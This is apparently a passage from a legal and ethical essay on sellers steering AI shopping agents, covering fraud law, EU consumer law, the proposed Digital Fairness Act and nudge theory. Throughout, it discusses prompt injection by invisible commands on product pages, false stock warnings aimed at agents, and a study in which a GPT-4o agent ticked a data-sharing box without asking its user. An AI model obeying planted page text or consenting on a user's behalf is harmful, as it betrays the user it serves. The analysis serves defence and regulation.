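A seller might say that the user is responsible if her agent is easily manipulated. On this view, she chose to use the agent, she could have picked a better one or checked the order herself, and sellers have no duty to protect her from her own software.

A burglar can't defend himself by pointing out that the lock was cheap, and courts take a similar view of lies. In the English case of *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor agreed to buy a house and join a legal practice after the seller overstated what the practice earned. The court let him out of the deal even though the seller had offered him papers that would have revealed the truth and he hadn't read them properly. English law also doesn't reduce the damages for a deliberate lie when the victim was careless.

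The comparison with a locked door fails in one important respect. The door marks a boundary, and a stranger who gets past it has done something wrong however he managed it. But a shopping agent comes to the seller's page looking for a reason to buy, and nearly everything on the page is there to influence visitors, much of it legitimately. So even if a tactic works on the agent, that alone doesn't show that the seller did anything wrong. We need some other reason to think the tactic was illegitimate. There is one for the false stock warning and the hidden command, but there may not be one for a product photograph that happens to appeal to a certain model.

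The user is also less responsible for her agent's weakness than a homeowner is for a weak lock, because she can't easily test the agent the way a homeowner can try the lock. A new release may even change the agent's habits without her noticing, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Still, some failures have nothing to do with the seller. If the agent reads an accurate "2.6 kg" as "1.6 kg", the user should take that up with the provider.

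### Lies told to representatives and machines

If a seller lies to a buyer's human agent and the agent signs a contract because of the lie, English and American courts generally let the buyer cancel the contract or sue, even if she never heard the lie. Any other rule would be hard to apply to companies, which can rely on a statement only through the people who work for them.

An English judge explained in 1903 that to deceive is to induce a man to believe that something false is true. On that view, a person who entered false details into a ticket machine might escape a charge of deception because no human being had believed them.

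Parliament closed this gap in the Fraud Act 2006. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation to gain money or property, or to cause someone a loss. Section 2(5) extends this to a representation that someone submits in any form to a system designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The government's explanatory notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine.

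A shopping agent appears to be such a system. A false stock warning that only software reads would then be a representation, if publishing a page for agents to fetch counts as submitting it. A dishonest seller commits the offence even if the agent resists or bag B turns out equally good, because the intention to gain is enough. The hidden command is harder to classify as a false representation, since "choose B" is neither true nor false. A prosecutor could argue that it implies a false claim about who is giving the instruction, and section 2(5) covers anything that implies a representation. English law also has separate offences of interfering with computers, which don't require a representation.

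A conviction would punish the seller but wouldn't by itself let the user sue. For a claim in deceit, she would have to show that somebody relied on the lie, and section 2(5) doesn't decide whether her agent's reliance counts as hers. The rule for human agents suggests that it should. To hold her to the contract, the seller has to treat the agent's acceptance as hers, so it would be odd if the seller could also claim that nobody held the false belief behind it.

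### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Sellers use software too, and a seller may not know what information its software gave an agent. Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded through an automated program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine left the exchange with very few prices. B2C2's program fell back on its programmer's preset emergency price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software, which was closing out two customers' positions, accepted that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

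Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had traded by mistake. This argument required B2C2 to have known about the mistake, but the programs had made the trades without human involvement. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts formed. The crucial question was whether he had set the emergency price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it, and meaning to profit from that. The judges found that he hadn't, and that he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if its data failed. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

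One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The case was about mistake, not deceit, but the majority's approach applies well to a seller who plans ahead. If the seller of B writes invisible text because it expects agents to mistake the text for an instruction from their users, it has the relevant knowledge when it writes the page, even if it was asleep at 3:01. The approach applies less well to a seller whose software tries hundreds of pages and keeps whichever sells the most bags, because perhaps no one working for the seller knows that the winning page contains a lie. Mance's question is more useful here, because we can ask what an honest seller would have thought on reading that page.

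The majority's approach is also hard to apply to the user's side. The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so it made sense to ask what the programmer had in mind. No programmer chose how a language model would respond to bag B's page, and the user wrote only a one-sentence request. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for machines that could be said to have a mind of their own.

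### Consumer law and the human buyer

Few people would sue over $35. A regulator is more likely to act, but the tests that consumer regulators apply describe a human buyer.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something likely to affect their choice. A false stock warning that people can also see would meet this test. If the seller shows the warning only to software, no consumer reads it. The FTC could argue that a consumer who shops through an agent acts reasonably and is misled about her purchase, but that stretches the wording of the test.

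The test for unfairness depends less on what anyone believes. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury, and a sleeping user can't avoid a command she can't see. A seller might reply that she could have asked to approve the order first. The test also requires injury, so a user whose bag B turned out equally good would have little claim under it.

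The main European law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A practice is misleading under the directive if it contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, and is also likely to cause her to take a "transactional decision" that she wouldn't otherwise have taken. The directive defines this as a decision taken by a consumer, so whether an agent's pick is the user's own choice is also a question of statutory interpretation. Lawmakers can at least settle the legal question by deciding that the agent's decision counts as the user's.

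EU consumer law uses as its benchmark an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, see no need to revise this benchmark fundamentally, although they would take account of how digital settings make people vulnerable. An average shopping agent would be an odder benchmark, because models differ so widely and can change with each release. It may be simpler to keep the human benchmark and ask what an average consumer would think of a tactic used on her agent if she could see it.

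The European Union's Digital Services Act also has a rule against dark patterns. It protects users of online platforms from designs that deceive or manipulate them, or that impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The rule applies only to platforms, so it wouldn't cover a seller's own website.

### The European Law Institute's proposals

Lawyers began working on these problems before shopping agents were common. In 2023 the European Law Institute, a non-profit that recommends legal reforms, published an interim report titled *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*. The report distinguishes the user's contract with the provider of her "digital assistant" from the contract the assistant makes with a seller on her behalf.

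According to the institute's Principle 2, the contract with the seller remains a consumer contract, and the seller's legal duties stay the same. Assistants vary in ability, and most sellers will have some customers who use one and some who don't. The European Court of Justice has also held that people don't stop being consumers because they are well informed. Sellers would therefore still have to provide the required information, even if only the assistant reads it.

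The institute discusses a case similar to the agent that resists. A seller gives misleading information, but the assistant finds the correct facts and decides based on them. The user may have no claim for compensation, because the seller's breach didn't cause her a loss, but public authorities could still penalise the seller. This seems right for bag B too. A seller who posts a false stock warning has broken a rule that protects everyone who shops there, whether or not a particular user can show that it cost her money.

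In Principle 6, the European Law Institute would extend existing consumer protection to attempts to manipulate consumers' assistants. It mentions prompt injection and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make software misclassify what it encounters, and suggests that design rules could require technical safeguards in the assistant to reduce these risks.

A safeguard can stop a hidden command from a seller no regulator could find, before anyone loses money. But it would do little against a false stock count, which looks exactly like a true one. Safeguards also put the work on the provider, while the seller faces no penalty for trying. The user needs both better safeguards and a law against manipulating the agent.

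The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes several of the final rules the institute adopted in April 2025, which have no legal force unless lawmakers take them up. Providers would have to warn users if they became aware of problematic trading partners, which might include a marketplace seller who hides commands in its pages. Article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions count as the consumer's when they depart from what she could reasonably expect. If a user asked for the lightest bag and her assistant obeyed the seller's hidden text instead, she could argue under this rule that the purchase shouldn't bind her.

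Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether the rules are fair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. That concern is serious for an honest shop that ships a bag and then learns that the order doesn't count, but much less so for a seller who caused the unpredictable behaviour. Tang and Dirk Staudenmayer, an official at the European Commission, also warned that heavy obligations could discourage innovation.

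### The Digital Fairness Act

Christoph Busch, a law professor who helped write the institute's rules, argued in 2025 that new European consumer legislation had to cover agents. According to Tamim's summary of his paper in *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (2025), a law that ignored agents would risk being outdated from the start, and existing rules had to work when machines carry out transactions.

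The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and carry over its substance. It covers AI agents through Article 3, which defines an "automated system" as software that can take actions and decisions with legal effects for its user, such as making contracts, without human intervention. A law firm cited in Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* says the definition also covers simpler shopping tools that follow fixed rules. The recitals, which explain the articles, state that consumers don't waive their rights by using an agent, even one that buys without asking. This is very close to the institute's Principle 2.

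The Article 26 duties that Legal 500 describes apply to businesses that offer agents to consumers. They cover the user's control over purchases and the provider's conflicts of interest, and would matter most in case 7, where the provider favours partner brands. They don't govern what an unconnected seller may put on a page for agents to read.

The more relevant provision here is Article 10(1), which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) examines. It would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike the rule in the Digital Services Act, it would apply to a seller's own website. A breach would count as unfair without further proof, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

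The hidden command probably doesn't manipulate the consumer, for the reasons that made the sleeping user a hard case. It more plausibly breaks the other half of the rule, because a person who ends up buying a different suitcase has arguably had her economic behaviour distorted, whether or not anything reached her mind. This reading depends on treating the agent's purchase as her behaviour, but a court that accepts that consumer law covers purchases by agents has little reason not to treat it that way. Because the test is what the design is likely to do, a seller could break the rule even if a particular agent resisted.

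The false stock warning is an easier case. The proposal lists 62 practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Ten are dark patterns, and Dolejš reports that one of these is creating an impression of scarcity. A regulator might therefore not need to show that the warning affected anyone's decision, whether a person's or an agent's.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply a year after they enter into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well where AI agents are involved. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticises the proposal more generally for leaving too much responsibility with users. As the proposal stands, a seller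 who sends false stock figures to agents through a data feed that shoppers never see could argue that it had neither deceived nor manipulated a consumer. Lawmakers could remove this doubt by extending Article 10(1) to interfaces that deceive or manipulate software acting for a consumer.

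## Which ways of influencing an agent are fair

Sellers mostly attract agents without lies or hidden commands. They cut prices, rewrite descriptions, buy better positions and display badges they have earned. The law mostly permits these methods when the customer is a person. Defenders of nudging argue that this kind of influence can be fair even when it changes what people choose, because some arrangement of the options is unavoidable, people can easily resist a nudge, and a good nudge serves people's own ends. These arguments were about human choosers, so each needs another look when an agent does the choosing.

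### Some arrangement is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, argue that an employer can't avoid influencing whether workers save. Automatic enrolment raised initial participation in one pension plan from 49 to 86 percent, but the old form influenced workers too, because the employer had chosen to set contributions at zero unless workers asked for something else. Requiring everyone to choose is also a design, and many workers would rather not have to. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, extends the point to online shops, writing that "no website lacks a design."

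In a passage that Collins quotes, Hausman and Welch agree that influence nobody can avoid must be permissible. But they think that someone who deliberately shapes a choice still imposes her will on the chooser, even if an unplanned arrangement would have swayed him just as much. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) replies to critics that people keep their agency because nudges leave them free to choose, and that they always exercise it within some arrangement. Koralus answers that although some arrangement is necessary, it needn't be one built to produce a particular choice. Many old cities grew up without planners, and calling their streets "urban planning" wouldn't show that planning is inevitable.

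The argument is much weaker when an agent does the shopping. A person can't take in fifty suitcases at once, so a shop has to decide which ones she sees first. An agent can read all fifty entries before comparing any of them, so the order need not affect its choice. Thaler and Sunstein themselves expected defaults to have little effect on fully rational choosers, at least when the stakes were high. Today's agents do respond to position, but a marketplace could easily reduce the effect by sorting the bags by weight for an agent that wants the lightest, or by shuffling them for every visit. Shuffling would be fair to sellers, since none would have a lasting advantage, but an agent swayed by position would still buy some users the wrong bag.

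Even for people, the argument excuses only unavoidable influence. Some bag has to come first in a list, but the marketplace doesn't have to sell that position. A product page needs some wording, but it doesn't need a badge, let alone a false stock warning or an invisible command. A platform has a good excuse if it had to put the bags in some order and did so without favouring anyone, but a seller who designed a page to make agents choose bag B doesn't have that excuse.

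### Whether anyone can resist

Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, argues that an influence can leave every option open and still take away some of a person's freedom of choice. She must also be able to turn down the suggested option easily if she doesn't want it. For Saghai, this has three conditions:

1. She can become aware of the pressure.
2. She can hold back from doing what it prompts her to do.
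3. Nothing about the influence or the situation seriously weakens these capacities, as time pressure, fatigue or deception might.

When an influence reaches many people, Saghai applies the standard to the average person among them. One of his examples is a television advertisement for a medicine, in which a monotonous voice lists the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Viewers can resist it, but not easily, so he calls it a "prod". He reserves "nudge" for influences that people can easily resist, and he suspects that marketers often prefer prods.

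Critics find easy resistance hard to define. They ask how an influence can reliably change what many people do if each could easily have resisted it. One possible answer is that most customers don't mind taking the fruit at the front of the line, so they have nothing to resist. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt describes a more political objection. Nudges are less conspicuous than taxes or mandates, and critics fear that citizens can't easily control a government that relies on nudges. A marketplace that arranges the options for millions of agents might have similar power over the agents' users.

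When an agent shops alone, the user never sees the option, so only the agent can resist a nudge, and how well it can do so depends on the model. In the grocery shop, Halimeh and colleagues found that reasoning weakened the effect of defaults but strengthened that of customer satisfaction labels. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) adapted an online shopping experiment to Jev and two other models that choose without generating text. All three responded more strongly to the automatic nudge than to the reflective one, the opposite of the pattern reported for reasoning agents. A nudge that one agent easily resists might therefore work on another, and the shop may not know which agent is visiting.

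Saghai's average person also has no good counterpart among agents. Affonso (2026) points out in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that a tactic that sways some shoppers fails on others because people vary, whereas a shared model tends to respond the same way across millions of purchases. A tactic that works on a popular model may therefore work on nearly everyone who uses it. A seller can test this in advance by running the model on its own page. If the model picks bag B in every trial, the seller can hardly claim that the model could easily have picked A.

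Whether an agent can resist an influence also depends on the user's request. Saghai says that his test doesn't apply to someone who has no relevant preference, because resisting means not doing what one doesn't want to do. An agent may have no wants of its own, but the request can stand in for them. A request for "the lightest bag under $200" gives the agent a reason to disregard a badge, while "a good suitcase" gives it much less reason to. In the experiments, stated preferences did weaken the effect of endorsements. Saghai wouldn't conclude that influencing an agent with the vaguer request is wrong, but the seller would need some defence other than resistibility.

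### Serving the user's own ends

According to Thaler and Sunstein, nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, compares a nudge to a GPS device, which overrides a driver's idea of the best route but lets her choose the destination. He admits that the standard is less helpful when people have no settled preference, or when the nudge itself creates one. In one of his examples, a default puts Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If the default had been an expensive plan with broad cover, she would have liked that too. Her judgement can't decide between these two plans, though it can rule out plans she would dislike.

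Critics think this problem is widespread. Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves", and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, says people often form their preferences as they choose. A longtime vegetarian won't order a steak, but the menu's font might change how she ranks unfamiliar vegetarian dishes. If so, she may have no true preference for a nudge to uncover. Hausman still supports some nudges because he thinks rules of thumb about prudent choices hold for most people.

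An agent's user has often stated a preference before any seller could influence it. If she asks for the lightest bag under $200, a seller who steers her agent to one 700 grams heavier is working against her request. That request makes the seller's influence easier to judge than influence in a cafeteria, where customers may not know what they want until they see it. Self-control also matters less for an agent, which doesn't get hungry while buying groceries, than for the people in some of Sunstein's examples, who struggle to smoke or drink less.

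A user who asks for "a good suitcase" may be in Mary's position, pleased with whichever bag arrives. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that a planner who doesn't know what people want could pick the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. A seller might similarly point to a low return rate, but this is weak evidence when the user hasn't seen the alternatives, because she can't regret missing a bag she has never heard of. Thaler and Sunstein also suggest asking people to choose explicitly, which works better with agents. The agent can ask the user whether weight matters more than sturdiness, and she can answer in a few seconds.

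Saghai notes that this defence covers only nudges meant to benefit the person nudged. Hausman calls marketing "the home of nudging", but sellers don't usually claim to serve the buyer's ends. The seller of B wants to sell B, so if its methods are fair, it must be for some other reason.

### The seller's side

The seller can argue that it never promised to present products neutrally. It pays for its page and has no duty to help a competitor by mentioning that A is lighter. Advertising is lawful, and buyers know that a shop praises its own goods. The user also has an agent to look after her interests, so the seller may reasonably look after its own.

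This argument is even stronger when the two sides bargain. The user doesn't want her agent to reveal the most she would pay, so she can't complain if the seller conceals the least it would accept. Bargainers also tolerate some false statements. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers may not make false statements of material fact, but according to a comment on the rules, statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. "We can't go below $180" might be a similar bluff. It is fair because both sides know the convention, so a seller has a weaker excuse for trying it on an agent known to believe everything it reads.

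Users also send agents to gain an advantage. An agent can compare fifty shops in a few minutes. Doctorow (2026), in *Agents vs ecommerce*, reports that some shoppers use agents to cheat, for instance by endlessly renewing a temporary hold on a used item so that nobody else can buy it. He also mocks plans for shopping agents that depend on everyone else setting aside their own interests. He criticises sellers too, and thinks many of them block agents because junk fees and personalised prices only work when prices are hard to compare. But if users may adopt software that ignores ordinary persuasion, sellers can fairly ask why they shouldn't adapt their persuasion to the software. Saghai allows that people may have to be more vigilant when they can expect others to use methods that are hard to resist. Providers can expect such methods in a marketplace.

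Sellers who write for agents can even help buyers. Affonso simulated a market in which six sellers of differing quality learned by trial and error how hard to optimise their descriptions for a biased shopping agent. When the platform ranked products by quality, this optimisation raised consumer surplus (measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price) by 9.6 percent. The better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so heavily optimised descriptions tended to be for better products.

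Together, these arguments justify partisan descriptions, silence about rivals, hard bargaining and pages written with software in mind, but not the invisible command. Adversarial dealing is fair partly because each side has someone working for it. If a seller gives the buyer's lawyer a forged note from the buyer, that goes beyond hard bargaining, because the buyer no longer has a lawyer working for her. The invisible command does much the same to the user's agent. The arguments don't justify the false stock warning either, since there is no convention that buyers should disregard stock counts. The seller has a complaint against shoppers who abuse holds, but that doesn't entitle it to deceive the next customer.

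Sellers also have a reason to want these limits. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which content planted on web pages made AI search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers used such attacks, the assistants recommended all the products less often. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by attacking but all are worse off if everyone does it.

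### Steering meant to help

Some steering is meant to benefit the user or the public. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) discusses how online shops can nudge people towards greener products while keeping every option available. Suppose a marketplace preselects a recycled-plastic version of each suitcase whenever an agent visits, and this version costs $8 more. In a similar example from Sunstein, George cares about both the environment and money. His government switches him to wind power at a slightly higher price unless he opts out, and he stays with it and says he approves.

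George at least knows about the arrangement. Agents in the grocery shop usually kept the preselected product, so for some models the green default would be almost a compulsory $8 charge that the user never noticed. Most of the benefit would also go to other people, so the marketplace couldn't defend the default by saying it served her goals unless she shared its concern for the environment. It could instead list each bag's recycled content next to its weight and price, so that an agent whose user cares about the environment could act on that information.

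A platform might also hold an agent's order from a suspected fraudster for, say, an hour. Hausman and Welch approve of cooling-off periods because these counteract poor decisions without pushing people towards any particular option. The hold seems fair for the same reason, as long as the platform explains it and the user can still go ahead. It would be unfair if the platform held orders mainly when agents were buying from competitors of its own brand. The seller deserves consideration too, because it may be new rather than fraudulent. An hour's delay and a chance to show that it is honest would harm an honest seller much less than being moved to the bottom of the list without notice.

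A platform that knows what agents trust can use that knowledge to protect users or to profit from them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that platforms could ban the tactics that mislead agents. But a platform could also show agents more recommendations from other agents if they trusted those more than the platform's own.

The hardest case is a nudge that helps the user but goes against her instruction. Suppose the marketplace knows from its returns that bag A's handle often breaks, so it quietly moves B to a position where her agent is likely to choose it. She might be grateful if she knew. The marketplace could say that it only changed the means to her goal, since she presumably wants a light bag so that she can travel easily, and a broken handle would spoil the trip. But it can't tell from her one-sentence instruction whether that is her reason, or whether she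 needs the lightest bag possible because her airline weighs cabin bags.

If the marketplace tells the agent about the handle, the agent can weigh the risk or ask the user, and her instruction still applies. If the handle is dangerous, the marketplace can openly stop selling A. That removes an option, but it treats her with more respect than quietly rearranging the page. Hausman and Welch found a subliminal message more troubling than a seat-belt law for a similar reason. If she learns that A is unavailable, she can look for it in another shop.

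### Three tests for the suitcase cases

The debate about nudging suggests three tests for steering an agent, though its participants didn't propose them for this purpose:

- Would the user endorse the influence if someone explained it to her? This endorsement test extends Thaler and Sunstein's standard of what people judge best for themselves.
- Does the influence work by informing the agent about the option? This information test extends Hausman and Welch's preference for persuading people with facts and valid arguments.
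- Would the influence still work if the agent were perfectly competent? This competence test extends Thaler and Sunstein's remark that defaults would hardly affect a fully rational chooser.

The competence test needs some adjustment. If the user asks for the lightest bag under $200, a competent agent buys A even after the seller of B cuts its price, so the test, applied literally, would make the price cut unfair. A better test is whether a competent agent would give the cue as much weight for some user with an ordinary request, such as "a good suitcase at a good price".

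| Case | Would the user endorse it? | Does it inform the agent? | Would it work on a competent agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price cut | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user cares about price |
| 2. Accurate specifications | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Paid top position | Only if it just gets B considered | Only if the agent would otherwise miss B | Only as far as paying is a sign of quality |
| 4. True "best seller" badge | Yes for "a good suitcase", no if it outweighs 700 grams for "the lightest" | Yes, slightly | Yes, slightly |
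| 5. False stock warning | No | No | Yes, if the agent can't detect the lie |
| 6. Invisible command | No | No | No |

The false stock warning exposes a weakness in the competence test, because even a perfect reasoner can believe a convincing lie. The endorsement test has a different problem: the user is not impartial. She might refuse to endorse honest bargaining that cost her $35, yet endorse a trick that got her a discount at another buyer's expense. It would be fairer to ask whether she could accept the practice as a general rule if she didn't know whether she would gain or lose from it.

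Whether a paid position is fair depends partly on how much of the list the agent reads. If it reads only the first ten products, it will never find a bag in fortieth place, so a seller who pays to move the bag into the top ten informs the agent that it exists. Advertising often informs people in the same way. An agent that reads the whole list learns nothing about the bag from its position, except perhaps that the seller could afford to pay.

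Affonso's simulation suggests that this sign of quality is only as reliable as the platform's ranking rule. When the platform and the sellers both learned from experience, the platform came to favour high bidders. Consumer surplus was 37.1 percent lower than in a market where the platform ranked by quality and sellers didn't optimise. The worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5 percent under quality ranking to 18.6 percent. But when Affonso fixed the ranking rule in advance, the sellers' optimising helped buyers as long as bids counted for no more than two thirds of the ranking, and did serious harm when only bids counted.

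These figures don't show how much real users lose, because the simulated agent is a formula whose position effects Affonso set to match tests of older models. In those tests, position mattered 8 to 10 times as much as differences in quality and price. The direction of the result is more credible than its size. A user could reasonably accept a marketplace that sells the top position among bags that already fit her request, but she has much less reason to accept one that gives the position to whoever pays most, regardless of fit.

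All three tests allow a seller to display a true badge, but they differ on how much it may influence the agent. The information test sets no limit, because a true badge informs the agent however strongly the agent reacts. Buecheler and colleagues can't supply a limit either, because their price-equivalent for an informative sentence combines the effect of the information with the effect of its presentation. The competence test does set a limit, since a suitcase's popularity is some reason to trust it but hardly a reason to choose it over one 700 grams lighter when the user asked for the lightest.

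If an agent overrates the badge, the fault lies mainly with the agent and its provider, because the seller has only displayed something true. The seller is more at fault if it discovers the error and raises its price to exploit it. The badge's meaning also matters. Anyone with the sales figures can check whether B is a best seller, but "Overall Pick", the label that swayed agents in the mock shop, is the marketplace's own opinion. If a marketplace secretly sold such a label to the highest bidder, it would misinform the agent just as the false stock warning does.

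## Consent and disclosure when an agent chooses for the user

A seller or platform that has steered an agent can still argue that the user consented. The argument is that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes and sellers try to influence buyers, so a user who sends an agent shopping accepts whatever happens. If she did consent, this is a good defence, because consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient commits an assault unless the patient has agreed to the operation.

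### Accepting the risk of a bad pick

Lawyers call this defence assumption of risk. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), a young man at Coney Island stepped onto the Flopper, a moving belt that made riders fall over, and broke his kneecap. New York's highest court rejected his claim because he could see other people falling when he got on. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that someone who takes part in such a sport accepts its obvious and necessary dangers, but that the case would have been different if the dangers had been hidden.

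Consent counts only if a person knows what she is agreeing to, agrees to it freely, and has agreed to what actually happened. Delegating a purchase can fail all three conditions.

Providers commonly warn that AI can make mistakes. A user can learn from this that her agent might misread a weight, but not that a page might contain orders addressed to the agent. Even if the provider also warned her about hidden commands, knowing about the risk wouldn't mean she had agreed to it. A passenger who walks past a sign about pickpockets hasn't given anyone permission to take his wallet. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a railway worker kept drilling rock although he knew that a crane was swinging stones over his head, and one fell on him. His employers argued that he had accepted the danger. The House of Lords held that continuing to work despite knowing about the danger didn't necessarily mean he had agreed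 to bear it.

Most users delegate freely, since they could buy the suitcase themselves on the shop's website. But a blind user may be unable to operate a badly designed checkout page, and a marketplace may block every agent except its own. If she has to use the marketplace's agent or go without the suitcase, her acceptance of the agent's faults counts for less as consent.

The main problem for the defence is the scope of the user's consent. A roulette player who bets on a single number on a European wheel has a 36 in 37 chance of losing. If the croupier rigs a spin so that she loses, he can't reply that she accepted those odds, because she accepted them only for a fair wheel. Similarly, a user may accept that her agent will sometimes buy the heavier bag by mistake, but that doesn't cover a seller who makes it buy the heavier bag every time. She also made her agreement with the provider and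 promised the seller of bag B nothing. If she accepted terms saying that the agent may err, she may have given up some complaints against the provider, though there may be duties that a provider can't ask her to waive.

Cardozo's phrase "obvious and necessary" is a useful guide to which dangers the user accepts when she delegates to an agent. She accepts hard bargaining, rising prices, labelled advertisements and shops that praise their own goods, because any market contains them. She also accepts that software will make some unplanned errors, such as choosing a lamp because of its place on the page. A hidden command is neither obvious nor necessary. A false stock warning may be obvious, in the sense that most people know some shops use them, but a market works well without it. Both conditions matter, because if a danger only had to be obvious, sellers could create consent to any tactic by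 using it until everyone expected it.

### When the agent agrees to something

An agent may also accept terms or share data for its user. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4o agent that had to subscribe to a content creator. The page included a confusingly worded box about personalised advertising. The agent assumed the box had to be ticked to subscribe and ticked it without asking the user, which allowed the site to share her information with advertisers. It isn't obvious that she consented to that sharing.

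The European Law Institute starts from a similar question in its 2023 report. Under its Principle 1, the law would treat whatever a consumer's digital assistant does, including making a contract, as the consumer's own act. The institute thinks this is justified only if she keeps enough control over the assistant. Providers would therefore have to design assistants so that she can:

- approve a contract, or object to it, before it binds her;
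- set and review the parameters that the assistant uses, such as a price limit;
- suspend the assistant or switch it off.

The European Law Institute preferred giving users a right to object over requiring their approval, because asking for approval each time would undo much of the benefit of automation. An app might tell the user that the agent is about to buy bag B and give her a short time to stop it. The institute also preferred this to a new period for changing her mind after the purchase, which would often duplicate consumers' existing right to cancel. Article 6 of the final rules, as the institute summarises it, requires suppliers to use a confirmation model, use an objection model, or let consumers opt out entirely.

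If the agent announces a purchase at 3:01 and the time to object ends at 3:11, a sleeping user's silence doesn't show that she is content with the choice. The provider could extend the period until morning, though she might then miss a bargain that ends overnight. She might accept that risk for a suitcase but not for a non-refundable plane ticket, so it would make sense to let her set the period.

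In the 2023 report, a consumer could be bound even by an action of her assistant that nobody had anticipated, unless national contract law, such as its rules on mistake, released her. Her remedy would be a claim against the provider for supplying a defective assistant. The final rules protect her more, since they limit the attribution of the assistant's actions to her when it departs from what she could reasonably expect.

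Attributing an AI agent's acts to its user settles who bears the loss when the agent errs. The user chose the agent and an honest seller did not, which is a good reason to hold her to the order, whether or not she consented to the particular item in any ordinary sense. But a seller who manipulated the agent can't treat its acceptance as her permission, just as a seller who lies to a buyer's human agent generally can't hold the buyer to the contract.

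Data protection law depends more directly on what the person decides. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes. The European Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that leaving a preselected box ticked doesn't meet this standard, partly because nobody can tell whether the person read the text beside it. An agent that ticks the box itself does at least act, but if a trick question led it to do so, the tick is a poor sign of what the user wants.

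The European Law Institute suggests in a footnote that an assistant shouldn't complete a contract in which a consumer provides personal data instead of money until she has expressly consented. Under this rule, an agent could spend $175 of her money without asking, but couldn't sign her up for a free app in exchange for her location history. This difference seems reasonable because a refund can restore the money, but nothing can undo what advertisers have learned about where she goes.

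#### What the agent knew

A seller might also argue that the user knew about a defect because her agent had read about it. Under the institute's Principle 3, sellers must still inform the consumer even if her assistant could find the facts itself. She and the assistant would receive the information required by EU law at the same time, perhaps with the notice that she can object, but the law doesn't require her to read it. The institute accepts that lawmakers may need to rethink this approach if assistants become more reliable than people at handling information.

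The assistant may also find information on its own. The institute would attribute this information to the consumer only if it was available to her, for instance in a log. If an agent read a forum post about bag B's wheels cracking and kept no record she could open, the seller couldn't say she knew about the wheels when she bought the bag.

"Available" should be read narrowly, though. A log of fifty product pages might contain the text of a hidden command, but few users would look for it. If a seller hides a command from the user, it would be perverse to treat her as knowing about it because her software copied it into a file.

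### Whether an approval step protects the user

The institute's conditions assume that users will make good use of a chance to object. Tang and colleagues tested a similar assumption by building sixteen mock websites, styled after services such as Amazon, Instagram and YouTube, each with a different dark pattern. Six agents carried out ordinary tasks on the sites, such as buying a product or posting a comment. Four were general-purpose models connected to a browser (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and two were products built to operate a computer (OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use). All six could abandon a task, as a frustrated person might.

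The researchers recorded whether each agent avoided the dark pattern and whether its stated reasons showed that it had recognised the pattern. No agent recognised more than six of the sixteen patterns, but all of them avoided those that rely on emotion or social pressure, such as false urgency and buttons worded to make people feel guilty. This seems to have been mostly luck, because the agents often took the first or cheapest option, which happened not to be the one the page promoted.

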